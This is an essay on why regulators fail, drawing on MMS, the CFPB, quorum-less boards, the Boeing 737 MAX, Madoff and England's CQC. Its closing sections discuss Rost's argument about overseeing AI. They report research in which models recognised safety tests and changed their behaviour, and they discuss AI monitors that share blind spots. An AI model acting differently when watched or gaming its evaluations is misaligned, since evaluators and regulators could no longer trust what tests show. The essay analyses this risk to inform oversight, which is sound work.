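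Lack of expertise and capture are hard to separate here, since an agency that cannot judge a technical standard will tend to accept the industry's version whether or not it has been captured. The blowout-preventer reports are especially informative because MMS had received independent advice and still did not require the second set of blades, which makes ignorance a poor explanation. Capture would explain the decision, but so would political pressure for production. The advice may also have been lost, since the Interior Department found that MMS had no system for tracking its research recommendations.

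Incapacity seems to explain more of the failure than capture does. It affected the agency's rules, permits, inspections and penalties, and the evidence for it comes from staffing records and budgets as well as testimony. The evidence for capture is convincing for some individual inspections and approvals, plausible for the cementing rule, and thin for the agency as a whole. The capture was also weak, since MMS still shut down 121 facilities over violations in 2009, which would not have happened without a regulator. The commission, too, found that regulators had lacked authority, resources and technical expertise. Its co-chair Bob Graham, quoted in ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*, said the disaster would probably not have happened if regulators had possessed "the capacity and will" to demand high standards.

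### Splitting the agency

The government's main structural remedy was to separate the agency's conflicting missions. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS broken up a month after the explosion and abolished it in June 2010. Revenue collection moved to a new office that October. In October 2011 the department divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

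If incapacity was the larger problem, we would expect reorganisation alone to leave much of it in place, and it seems to have done so. After the split, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department still had limited ability to evaluate risk and was struggling to hire, retain and train staff. Ten years after the spill, a seven-year veteran of the safety bureau told E&E News, "I've never seen anything this broken" (*'Broken' Interior agency struggles 10 years after Gulf spill*). The article relied on nine current and former employees and industry officials, most of them anonymous, so it is better evidence of discontent than of unsafe conditions.

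A 2026 proposal would recombine the agency's successors. Carrigan's work offers some support for this, because separate bodies find it harder to coordinate related tasks. But if the merger puts leasing and safety back under the same managers, it will restore the conflict that probably did the most damage at MMS.

### The case for closeness

Carpenter and Moss believe people diagnose capture far too often, and MMS shows how this can mislead reformers. If capture is the problem, it makes sense to separate missions, tighten ethics rules and keep officials away from the industry. But these reforms could hurt an agency that mainly lacks expertise, because much of that expertise is in the industry.

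MMS hired inspectors with oil industry experience partly because it had no programme to train others. Suppose an inspector from outside the industry recognises 40% of serious problems and acts on 90% of those, while an industry veteran recognises 80% but, out of sympathy, acts on only 60% of those. The outsider then acts on 36% of all serious problems and the veteran on 48%. The veteran remains the better choice unless sympathy cuts that 60% to below 45%. These figures are invented, and sympathy could also affect which problems the veteran looks for, but they show that some bias can be worth accepting in return for knowledge. Government AI testers, who depend on companies for access to their models, face the same trade-off.

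Inspectors with close ties to a company do not always favor it. One MMS inspector arrived at a platform and found that the operator had flown in the inspector's brother, who worked for the company elsewhere, to act as its compliance officer. The inspector refused to inspect the platform until someone else replaced his brother. An agency can also limit the risk while keeping inspectors who know the industry. The US nuclear and mine safety regulators rotated inspectors among sites, whereas MMS sent a single inspector on 41% of its inspections in 2009.

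### What outsiders could have seen before 2010

Most of the public warnings about MMS concerned money. Brian told Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had published five reports on the agency since 1995, mainly about lost royalties. A week after the inspector general's 2008 reports, the chairman of a U.S. House of Representatives committee asked whether the ethical failures were "just the tip of the iceberg". In October 2009, House Oversight Committee Republicans (2009) blamed "cozy relationships with industry officials" and mismanagement for billions in lost revenue. Anyone who concluded from these warnings that safety regulation was weak would have been right mostly by luck, because the scandal was in a different division.

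The evidence about safety was less dramatic, and some of it had been public for years. By February 2003, a reader could have compared the proposed drilling rule with the final one and seen that MMS had raised the cementing problem and then left it to the industry. MMS put its research studies online without summarizing what it had done about them, but an outsider could have picked a few recommendations and asked whether MMS had acted on them. In March 2010, GAO reported that the agency had no handbook for environmental reviews in Alaska, although departmental policy required one.

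Staffing was probably the clearest sign. A consultant warned MMS in May 2007 that its staff had shrunk by 36% since 1983, while oil production had grown by 185% since 1982. Outsiders may not have seen that report, but they could have asked for the number of inspectors and compared it with the growth in deepwater wells. In February 2010, two months before the explosion, the Interior Department requested funding for six more inspectors.

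## When a body lacks the staff, money or members to act

MMS was short of people, and six more inspectors would have increased its force in the Gulf by only about a tenth. An oversight body can also run short of money or lose its legal power to make decisions, and each loss looks different from outside. People usually leave gradually, and replacing them is slow because new examiners need training. A shortage of money can halt travel, contracts and lawsuits while every employee stays on the payroll. A board can no longer make binding decisions from the day its membership falls below its quorum, the minimum number required, however large its staff and budget.

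### Capacity per unit of workload

A staff count means little until somebody compares it with the amount of work. A simple measure is:

capacity per case = (staff now ÷ staff before) ÷ (workload now ÷ workload before)

If a body's staff fall by 15% while its workload doubles, it has 42.5% of its former capacity for each case (0.85 ÷ 2). Anyone who looks only at the staff cut will miss most of the loss.

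The doubling is hypothetical, but the SEC did lose about 15% of its staff in the few months between the start of the fiscal year and May 2025, according to its chairman, Paul Atkins. Crenshaw cited that figure in *Remarks by Commissioner Crenshaw Before SEC Speaks* and asked whether the agency still had the capacity to prevent a crisis. At MMS, the staff hardly changed but the workload grew, so the number of inspectors per deepwater well fell by roughly nine-tenths.

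The percentage of staff lost understates the damage when some duties stay the same size. If a team of ten uses three people to write reports that the law requires, seven are left to inspect. If the team shrinks to five, the reports still take three people and only two are left to inspect, so a 50% cut in staff removes 71% of the inspectors.

Agencies can also choose part of their own workload. An inspectorate that loses half its staff and opens half as many cases has the same number of staff per case, but it checks half as much. A safer measure divides staff by something the agency doesn't control, such as the number of firms it is supposed to oversee.

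### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to police loans and other consumer financial products. In February 2025 President Trump put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge of it. Trump called the bureau a "very important thing to get rid of", and the district court's opinion in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* opens with this and similar statements. On 28 March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the bureau to rehire the employees it had dismissed, restore the contracts it had cancelled and refrain from mass layoffs.

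The administration had tried to cut up to 90% of the staff. A year later it proposed a smaller cut. Gradler (2026), in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, recommended keeping 556 employees. Gradler was the bureau's deputy director, and his figures show where the cuts would fall:

| Part of the bureau | Authorised posts, 2025 | Employees, March 2026 | To keep | Share of authorised posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
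| Supervision (examines firms) | 523 | 350 | 77 | 15% |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 | 20% |
| Research, monitoring and regulations | 228 | 142 | 125 | 55% |
| Consumer complaints | 136 | 116 | 81 | 60% |
| Whole bureau | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 | 32% |

The complaints office, which the public deals with directly, would keep 60% of its posts. Someone who phoned the complaint line after the cuts might notice no difference. The deepest cut would be to examinations, which are confidential, so outsiders would be least able to see its effects. This pattern has an innocent explanation, since the law specifically requires a complaint line and much of the system is automated.

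Supervision has continued on a smaller scale. The bureau carried out 107 examinations in 2024 and planned 64 for 2026. It planned almost as many at banks and other deposit-takers (42, down from 46) but far fewer at other financial companies (22, down from 61). The plan would keep only 75 of 463 authorised examination posts, which would cut the number of posts per examination to about 27% of its former level. Enforcement also continued. Eight public cases were pending at the end of 2025, after the new leadership had resolved seven and dropped 19.

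### The administration's reasons

Gradler argued that the old examinations were wasteful. Eight examiners would spend eight weeks at a firm, often working from hotel rooms, with few limits on what they looked for. He proposed sending smaller teams of experienced examiners on shorter visits to look into specific questions. He also pointed out that the law requires the bureau to supervise according to risk, so it never had to examine every firm every year.

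This is more plausible than an 84% cut in examination posts suggests. An examination by eight people for eight weeks takes 64 examiner-weeks, so 107 of them would take 6,848. At 45 working weeks a year, that would occupy about 152 people, or a third of the bureau's 463 posts. The remaining time may have gone on preparation, reports and checking that firms had fixed earlier problems. Some posts may have been vacant, and some time may have been wasted. If 75 examiners also spent a third of their time on site, each of the 64 examinations would get about 17 examiner-weeks, or four people for a month. That might be enough to answer a narrow question about one product, but it is a poor way to find problems nobody is already looking for.

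The administration's second reason was a lack of money. The Federal Reserve funds the bureau, and in July 2025 Congress lowered the limit on what the bureau can draw to $466.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Shumate, McArthur and colleagues (2026), in *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal, for a Limited Remand*, told the appeals court that the bureau needed $677.5 million a year to keep complying with the injunction. They expected that by the last quarter of 2026 its cash reserves would be too low to cover the difference.

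The new limit makes some cuts hard to avoid, but it doesn't explain their size. The limit is 31% below what the bureau said it needed, while the plan would remove 53% of the bureau's remaining employees. Gradler wrote that the leadership's "discretionary priorities" also drove the plan. An elected president is entitled to have priorities, and Gradler supported this by quoting Judge Jackson's own opinion.

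The leadership's public statements make its assurances harder to accept. Shumate and colleagues told the court that the bureau would not close if the injunction ended. But Banking Dive reported that Vought had said in a podcast the previous October, "We want to put it out", and predicted success within two or three months. The bureau was then arguing that it could not lawfully request money from the Federal Reserve. Judge Jackson rejected that argument in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules* (2025). A union official quoted by Government Executive (2026) called the claim that a third of the staff could do the job "laughable".

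### What the courts preserved

The courts have protected the employees' jobs better than their work. The injunction barred work stoppages as well as layoffs, but in April 2025 the appeals court allowed the bureau to stop work that its leaders had assessed as unnecessary to its legal duties. An examiner in California told NOTUS, for its article *Diminished But Still Alive*, that they had received no assignments in the 17 months since Trump took office, when they would normally have carried out eight or nine examinations. This is only one person's account, but it shows how a staff count can overstate a body's capacity.

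Staff also left without any mass layoff. In May 2026 the bureau said it would move all its employees to Washington, which was likely to make many of them resign. According to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB’s New DC Home Set to Match Trump’s Plan to Shrink Agency* (2026), the new headquarters had room for about 550 people, almost exactly the number in the plan that the injunction was blocking.

A three-judge panel overturned the injunction in August 2025, but the full appeals court then set the panel's judgment aside. In June 2026 the full court sent the case back to Judge Jackson and refused to let the layoffs begin in the meantime, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reported. The next month, the bureau and the union asked her to pause the dispute over the plan until 60 days after the Senate confirmed Brian Johnson as the new director, or until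 3 January 2027 if it had not confirmed him by then. She agreed, with changes to the reporting schedule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation* (2026).

Vought's term expired in August, and his deputy, Mark Paoletta, became acting director. In early December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still urging senators to confirm Johnson (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026). The bureau approaches the end of 2026 with its statute intact, a temporary head and an unresolved case about its size. Its supervision of non-bank companies, where planned examinations fell by 64%, is closer to hollowed out than its supervision of banks, where they fell by 9%.

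Officials announced their intentions in February 2025, and a public court filing gave the staffing figures 13 months later. It was much harder to learn whether the people still on the payroll had any work.

### Boards without enough members

Losing members can have opposite effects on two boards, depending on their statutes. In September 2025 a resignation left the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, with one commissioner in its five seats. When a new chairman arrived that December, the remaining commissioner left, so the number stayed at one. The law lets whoever remains exercise all of the commission's powers, so the CFTC could still make rules and bring cases, but it lost internal scrutiny. It had no second commissioner to criticise its direction in public, as Crenshaw could at the SEC.

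Other boards must stop when they have too few members:

| Body | Period without enough members | What continued | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal | January 2017 to March 2022 | Its judges heard appeals and issued initial decisions | Final rulings on petitions to review those decisions |
| US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law | September 2019 to December 2020, apart from about a month; lost its quorum again in May 2025 | Staff published campaign finance reports and received complaints | New investigations, penalties, rules and formal advice |
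| Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Since December 2019 | Lower panels heard trade disputes and issued reports | Rulings on appeals |

All three still appeared to be operating, since they kept their websites and procedures and people could still file papers with them. The Merit Systems Protection Board's last remaining member, Mark Robbins, kept reading cases and recording votes for two years, but the votes lapsed when he left in 2019. The board then had no members for three years. By the time it regained a quorum, 3,793 cases were waiting, and the new members needed more than two years to clear them.

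A missing quorum can also disable the parts of a system that still work. A country that loses before a WTO panel can keep the panel's report from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States caused the vacancies by blocking appointments, arguing that the Appellate Body had exceeded its authority and ignored its deadlines. In 2020 the European Union and some other members set up a substitute arbitration system, but it covers only the countries that joined.

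Federal employees had a better option because they could take an initial decision straight to a federal court. But if their agency petitioned the Merit Systems Protection Board, they had to wait. This matters for the CFPB because Shumate and colleagues argued that employees who lost their jobs would have an adequate remedy at the board. The board had a quorum when they wrote, but had lacked one for several months of 2025.

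An oversight body's inability to act can do permanent damage if a legal deadline passes in the meantime. The government generally has five years to seek penalties for campaign finance violations, so a violator can escape them if the Federal Election Commission goes too long without enough members to act. A full commission can also fail to act. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and major decisions need four votes, so a party-line split blocks them. An outsider should therefore count a body's decisions as well as its members.

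Loss of a quorum is unusually easy to predict because boards publish when their members' terms end. The United States had been blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body for more than two years before the body became unable to hear new appeals on 11 December 2019. Anyone with a list of the members' terms could have worked out that date in advance.

### Whether inspections change outcomes

Losing inspectors matters only if inspections do some good. This is hard to show, because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, which may have more accidents afterwards even if the visits help. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's workplace safety regulator had assigned at random. They compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with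 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival. If each workplace would otherwise have ten injuries a year, cancelling 400 inspections would lead to about 376 more injuries a year for as long as the effect lasts. The loss could be larger, because the comparison leaves out safety improvements that firms make merely because an inspector might come. But the study covered physical workplaces with visible hazards, so the result may not apply to examinations of banks or AI companies.

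Johnson, Levine and Toffel later estimated, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), that the federal safety regulator could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces better. With this improvement, a regulator could lose half its inspections and still prevent as many injuries as before.

But cutting staff doesn't improve targeting by itself, and good targeting requires people who can analyse risk. The CFPB plan would keep most of the research division, which could help, but it would cut the office for supervision policy and operations from 72 employees to one.

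### Telling waste from lost capacity

Fewer staff may mean weaker oversight, or the agency may have cut work that achieved little. Staff numbers don't show which is true. Neither does the number of violations found, which falls both when firms behave better and when nobody looks for violations. The CFPB has also changed what counts as a finding. Its examiners will now focus on actual harm to consumers and leave out potential harm, so its totals would fall even if firms behaved as before.

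Records of the old examinations would be more useful. If examiners found nearly all the serious problems in the first three weeks of an eight-week visit, the last five weeks were probably wasteful. If many of the worst problems emerged late, shorter visits will miss similar ones.

Another test is to re-examine closed cases. Gradler reported that in the past year supervisors had satisfactorily resolved more than 2,000 outstanding demands for corrections, some dating from 2012. That would be an impressive gain in efficiency only if the firms had fixed the problems, rather than staff simply closing the files. An independent examiner could check a random 100 of these cases. Finding five problems still uncorrected would support Gradler's account, while finding 50 would suggest that the bureau had cleared much of its backlog without getting the problems fixed.

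It also matters whether somebody else is doing the work. Gradler noted that state attorneys general had continued some cases after the bureau withdrew, and had won good results for consumers. But the states had been partners in those cases from the start, so their success is weak evidence about cases that only the bureau would have brought. Other federal supervisors have been shrinking too. An American Prospect article by a critic of the cuts reported that the Federal Reserve was reducing its bank supervision staff by 30%. Removing duplicate oversight is harder to justify if all the duplicates are shrinking at once.

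The best available test may be to compare banks with other financial companies, which faced a much deeper planned cut in examinations. Harm to the two groups' customers should follow much the same trend as before if the lost examinations were mostly waste, but it should grow faster among the non-bank companies' customers if they were useful. Complaints to the bureau are an obvious measure of harm, but the bureau is introducing new screening for fraudulent and duplicate complaints, which could affect the two groups differently. Researchers would therefore need to check the results against lawsuits and complaints to state regulators.

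## When overseers cannot understand what they oversee

An agency with plenty of staff, money and board members can still miss the problems it exists to find if nobody who handles the evidence understands it. This is easy to confuse with capture, since in both cases the agency tends to accept what the industry proposes. Capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, requires deliberate steering, but an honest official may approve a company's safety analysis without any such steering because they cannot follow it.

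One way to test whether ignorance is an agency's only problem is to give it competent independent advice and see whether its decisions change, as they should if it is. The Minerals Management Service largely did not change its decisions after receiving the reports on blowout preventers. Extra money does not reliably fix ignorance, because an agency that cannot recognise expertise may hire the wrong people.

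Sometimes the knowledge an overseer needs exists mainly inside the regulated firm, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Other agencies employ experts but fail to consult them, as the SEC did in the Bernard Madoff case, or break up teams that had built up expertise, as England's health and care regulator did in 2023.

### Why complexity favours the industry

After the 2008 financial crisis, some reformers wanted to break up the big banks and others wanted to leave them alone. Congress mostly took a middle course and gave the regulators more power and capacity. McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, used a mathematical model to examine what regulators can achieve when the industry knows far more than they do. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a later article by McCarty, sets the problem up as follows:

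1. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm.
2. The firm knows what different rules would do. The agency does not, and it finds independent expertise very hard to build.
3. The agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself.
4. The more complex the subject, the closer the resulting policy comes to what the firm wanted.

The agency in this model can be entirely honest and still give way, because it cannot tell which of the firm's arguments are true. The article also finds that a firm puts less effort into regulating itself when its aims differ from the agency's, because the agency could use what the firm discovers against it. A tougher agency may therefore have less information to learn from.

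Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book containing McCarty's chapter, uses the term "expertise rents" for what a firm gains from knowing more than its regulator. Because of these rents, a legislature might even prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry. This argument is a more formal version of the case for hiring industry veterans as inspectors.

A simplified example, not McCarty's own, shows how this affects the choice to regulate. Suppose a product is worth 100 to the public under ideal rules and does net harm of 20 under no rules, while a ban is worth zero. Suppose the agency cannot judge a share k of the rules, and the firm in effect writes that share. The product is then worth 100(1 − k) − 20k, or 100 − 120k. If k is 0.5, the firm in effect writes half the rules, and many observers would suspect capture. But the public still gains 40, which is more than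 it would gain under a ban or no rules. Once k passes about 0.83, a ban is better. The example overstates the benefit of regulation, because it leaves out the agency's running costs and any false assurance the agency creates.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter conclude that nobody should infer capture merely from the industry's success, especially in a complex field. They also warn against assuming that complexity leaves only two options, a ban or no regulation. Their counterexample is American drug regulation, where the regulator makes up for much of its disadvantage by demanding information. A company must run clinical trials and hand over the results before it can sell a new drug, so the rules produce knowledge that neither side had before.

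Wallach doubts two of the assumptions behind McCarty's results: that anyone who spends enough can find out what a rule will do, and that firms fully understand the harm they cause. The second matters more for safety, because a regulator that defers to a firm at least benefits from the firm's knowledge, but it gains nothing if the firm does not understand its own product.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing did not fully understand the 737 MAX, and its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), understood it even less. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. Two MAX crashes later killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

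The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

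Boeing at first limited each of these movements to 0.6 degrees. During development it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change. Key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots should get also needed to know about it to judge the risk, but the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that they said they had not known.

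Delegation made such gaps more likely. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets employees of an aircraft maker carry out certification work on its behalf. The government then doesn't have to employ a second set of engineers for every aircraft, and the people closest to a design often know it best. But Boeing pays these representatives, and the FAA may hear only what they pass on. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly. According to Business Jet Traveler, nobody relayed the concerns to the FAA, and they did not lead to adequate design changes.

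Delegation also reduces an agency's understanding over time. An FAA engineer who only reads Boeing's summaries gets less practice than one who runs the tests, and so becomes worse at judging later summaries.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives reasons to doubt that Boeing understood MCAS either. The project's chief engineer approved the software without fully understanding it. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulated MCAS failure and called the result catastrophic. Boeing also planned to play down MCAS, and references to it were removed from pilots' materials. So the FAA's ignorance was partly the result of concealment, which greater technical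 skill would not have fully overcome.

An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. A February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, as AVweb reported. In particular, the guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so an agency that concentrated on a list of changes could easily overlook how they worked together.

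"Regulatory capture", which the House committee staff blamed, is an unconvincing explanation for the original approval of MCAS, because the certification engineers could not have knowingly favoured Boeing over a change they had never heard of. Capture might explain why the FAA delegated so much, and it more plausibly explains the agency's response to the first crash. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. By then the agency understood the danger well enough to act, but it relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on new software, and it grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

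In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more say over which of their employees may act on its behalf. This should help with concealment, but the FAA still needs engineers who can evaluate the information. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported two months later that the FAA was still short of engineering resources and had not put thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives in place. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The agency needed evidence from those tests to judge for itself whether the MAX could fly again. In September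 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that individual aircraft need before delivery, a task the agency had taken back for the MAX in 2019.

Outsiders had almost no chance of discovering the flaw in MCAS before the first crash, when even the pilots had not heard of the software. The FAA's weakness as an overseer was easier to see. In October 2015, 17 months before the FAA certified the MAX, the inspector general reported publicly that the agency lacked an effective staffing model and a risk-based process for overseeing delegated work. In the four months between November 2018, when Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and the second crash, anyone could also have asked which FAA engineers had assessed the software and what they had known about it.

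### Madoff and the check nobody made

Madoff claimed to buy shares in large American companies and to limit both gains and losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. An examiner who understood options could have seen that this strategy did not explain Madoff's steady returns. The SEC had people who understood options, but the examiners it sent were looking for front-running instead.

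Several complaints had pointed the SEC to the right question. The SEC Office of Inspector General traced the first to 1992, when another firm was offering customers supposedly safe investments with very consistent returns. The SEC suspected that firm of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that it had placed all the money with Madoff, but did not properly examine what Madoff was doing with it. The analyst Harry Markopolos sent the agency versions of a much more technical complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", called a Ponzi scheme highly likely and listed about 30 warning signs, including the unrealistic volume of options Madoff would have needed. In May 2003 a hedge fund manager separately questioned whether Madoff was trading the options he claimed, and in April 2004 SEC staff found similar doubts in another firm's internal emails.

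Many of these warnings required specialist knowledge to evaluate, but an examiner could have carried out the best test of them without knowing anything about options. Shares that Madoff held for his customers should have appeared in the records of the Depository Trust Company, the central record-keeper for American securities, and the examiner could have compared those records with the holdings on Madoff's statements. Madoff gave investigators his account number there in 2006. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to check it and thought he was finished. After he confessed in December 2008, an SEC lawyer needed little more than a phone call to the depository to confirm that he had not been trading with his customers' money.

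The SEC therefore failed partly because its staff lacked expertise and partly because they used poor judgement. Expert staff would have taken the options argument seriously, but a careful novice might have done as well by refusing to rely on documents from the suspect. The inspector general did not find that an SEC assistant director's relationship with Madoff's niece had influenced the examinations.

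Outsiders could learn more about Madoff than about the SEC. A prospective client could have read the 2001 articles, asked for independent proof of the holdings, or looked up his auditor, a tiny accounting practice that was an odd choice for a business handling billions of dollars. But outsiders could not see that the examiners lacked relevant experience, because SEC inquiries are confidential. Markopolos was in a better position than most to suspect it, since he had sent the SEC a detailed, testable allegation three times in five years and could see that Madoff was still in business.

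### England's Care Quality Commission

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and rates hospitals, care homes, family doctors and other services in England, built specialist teams and later dismantled them. It began work in 2009 with generalist inspectors who checked whether services complied with standards. After a series of critical reports, it switched in 2013 to larger, more expert teams under three chief inspectors. In 2023 it moved its inspection staff from three sector directorates into local teams that covered every kind of service.

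The Commission had sensible reasons for the change. It wanted a simpler system that used more data and sent inspectors where the risk was greatest. Local teams could also, in principle, follow patients who move between a hospital, a family doctor and a care home. But *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (Dash, 2024), written for the government, found that the Commission had lost expertise, relationships and credibility as a result. Dash heard of inspectors who had never been inside a hospital before inspecting one, and of a care-home inspector who had never met a person with dementia.

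A new assessment framework gave these generalists a common method. It had 34 statements about the quality of care and six categories of evidence for each, or up to 204 combinations in a full assessment, although inspectors applied only some of the statements to any one service. Dash found that the framework gave too little weight to whether care worked and little guidance on what care should look like at each rating. An inspector new to hospitals cannot make up for that lack of guidance, as an experienced one can, by comparing a ward with others they remember.

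The Commission also carried out fewer inspections and assessments, down 58% from almost 15,800 in 2019 to 6,700 in 2023. If the number of services had stayed the same, the average gap between visits would have become about 2.4 times as long. Loss of expertise probably explains only part of this. New computer systems worked badly and wasted much staff time, and the Commission was also recovering from the pandemic. More inspections by the same people would have made the ratings more recent but not necessarily better.

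With fewer visits, ratings grew old. Dash reported in her interim findings of July 2024 that about one in five of the places the Commission could rate had never been rated, and that the oldest hospital rating was about ten years old. Even a recent overall rating could mislead, because the Commission sometimes calculated it from inspections spread over several years. A hospital's rating might combine a new judgement of its management with a much older one of its safety. Dash wrote that this "cannot be credible or right".

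In a survey by the Commission, 76% of respondents had considered an inspection report and rating when choosing a care home, and one in ten had changed their choice after checking. The review does not show how many patients were harmed as a result, and it relies heavily on interviews and emails, which may over-represent unhappy people. But Dash heard from more than 300 people, including most of the Commission's executives, and found their accounts highly consistent.

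The Commission has since reversed much of the reorganisation. In 2025 it appointed chief inspectors for hospitals, mental health, primary care and adult social care, and that October it proposed replacing the single framework with a separate one for each sector. Rebuilding a team takes much longer than appointing a chief inspector, so a better measure of progress would be how many inspectors have worked in the kind of service they inspect.

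Outsiders could have followed the decline more easily than in either American case. The Commission publishes dated reports and ratings, so anyone could have counted the inspections each year and worked out how old the ratings were, well before the review began in May 2024. The loss of expertise was harder to measure, but the 2023 reorganisation was publicly known, and the Commission had already tried and abandoned generalist inspection. The best source was its staff, who Dash reports had recognised in advance that the changes would cause problems.

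### Rost's argument about AI

Better staffing and better management could have prevented most of the failures at the FAA, the SEC and the CQC. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that advanced AI may create a gap in understanding that such remedies cannot close. The argument has five parts:

1. Oversight works only if the overseer can independently evaluate what it oversees. Rost calls this condition "cognitive comparability".
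2. The most capable AI systems already match or exceed their evaluators on some tasks, and the gap will widen if the systems improve faster than people do.
3. Disclosure helps when an overseer could understand a system but cannot see it. For example, courts use a simple statistical tool called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, and any trained reviewer could assess it once the secrecy ended.
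4. Disclosure stops helping when the system reacts to being examined. Rost cites research in which AI models recognised safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80% and adjusted their behaviour. An evaluator with complete access to such a model might still not know what it would do outside the test.
5. Oversight that depends on following a system's reasoning will therefore weaken as AI advances, even if companies disclose everything.

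The first premise is too strong as stated. A patient can sensibly trust a surgeon without being able to evaluate the operation, because other surgeons can evaluate it. Rost answers that people can rely on experts they do not understand because experts check one another, have track records and disagree in public. A system more capable than every human expert would have no such community around it, and it would earn much of its track record in tests that it might have learned to game.

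The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which describes a problem older than AI. Madoff also adjusted his behaviour to suit his examiners, by giving them false records. More disclosure from him would only have produced more false records, whereas the depository's records would have exposed him at once. So disclosure fails against a strategic subject when the overseer has no independent evidence to compare it with. If Rost is right, AI differs in that there may be no independent source like the depository. An inspector can count the centrifuges in a nuclear plant, but a test of an AI model can show only that it has some ability, not that it lacks one.

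Rost compared six existing arrangements on six criteria, such as accountability and whether somebody outside can correct or stop the system. One of them, international nuclear inspection, served only as an analogy. The other five run from the least to the most capable AI:

| Arrangement | Criteria rated "strained" or "failing", out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in US courts | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | 1 |
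| The European Union's AI Act | 3 |
| UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The ratings get worse towards the bottom, but Rost concedes that weak institutional design could explain this as well as AI capability does. The medical-device regulator has decades of experience and legal powers, including recalls. UK AISI has no power to block a model, and the companies' commitments are voluntary. Ordering the arrangements by the institution's age and strength would fit the ratings about equally well. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which barely form a trend. Rost also assigned every rating alone and offers the patterns as hypotheses.

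The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that capability causes oversight to fail. The evidence that models recognise tests supports it better, because that evidence does not depend on the ratings. Rost suggests a way to separate the two explanations. A very capable system that does not react to its overseers, such as one that predicts protein shapes, should remain governable through disclosure. A less capable system that behaves strategically should be harder to govern. If institutional strength mattered most, this difference would matter much less.

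### Overseeing without following every step

The most promising reply to Rost is that overseers have never needed to follow every step of what they check. They can use AI tools to examine AI systems, which would let their understanding grow along with the systems they oversee. Rost mentions mutual oversight among AI systems as a subject for research. Its value depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. If two AI reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous behaviour independently, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same behaviour, perhaps because one company trained both, they still miss 20%. A regulator whose only tools come from the firm it oversees would be in much the same position as the FAA reading Boeing's summaries.

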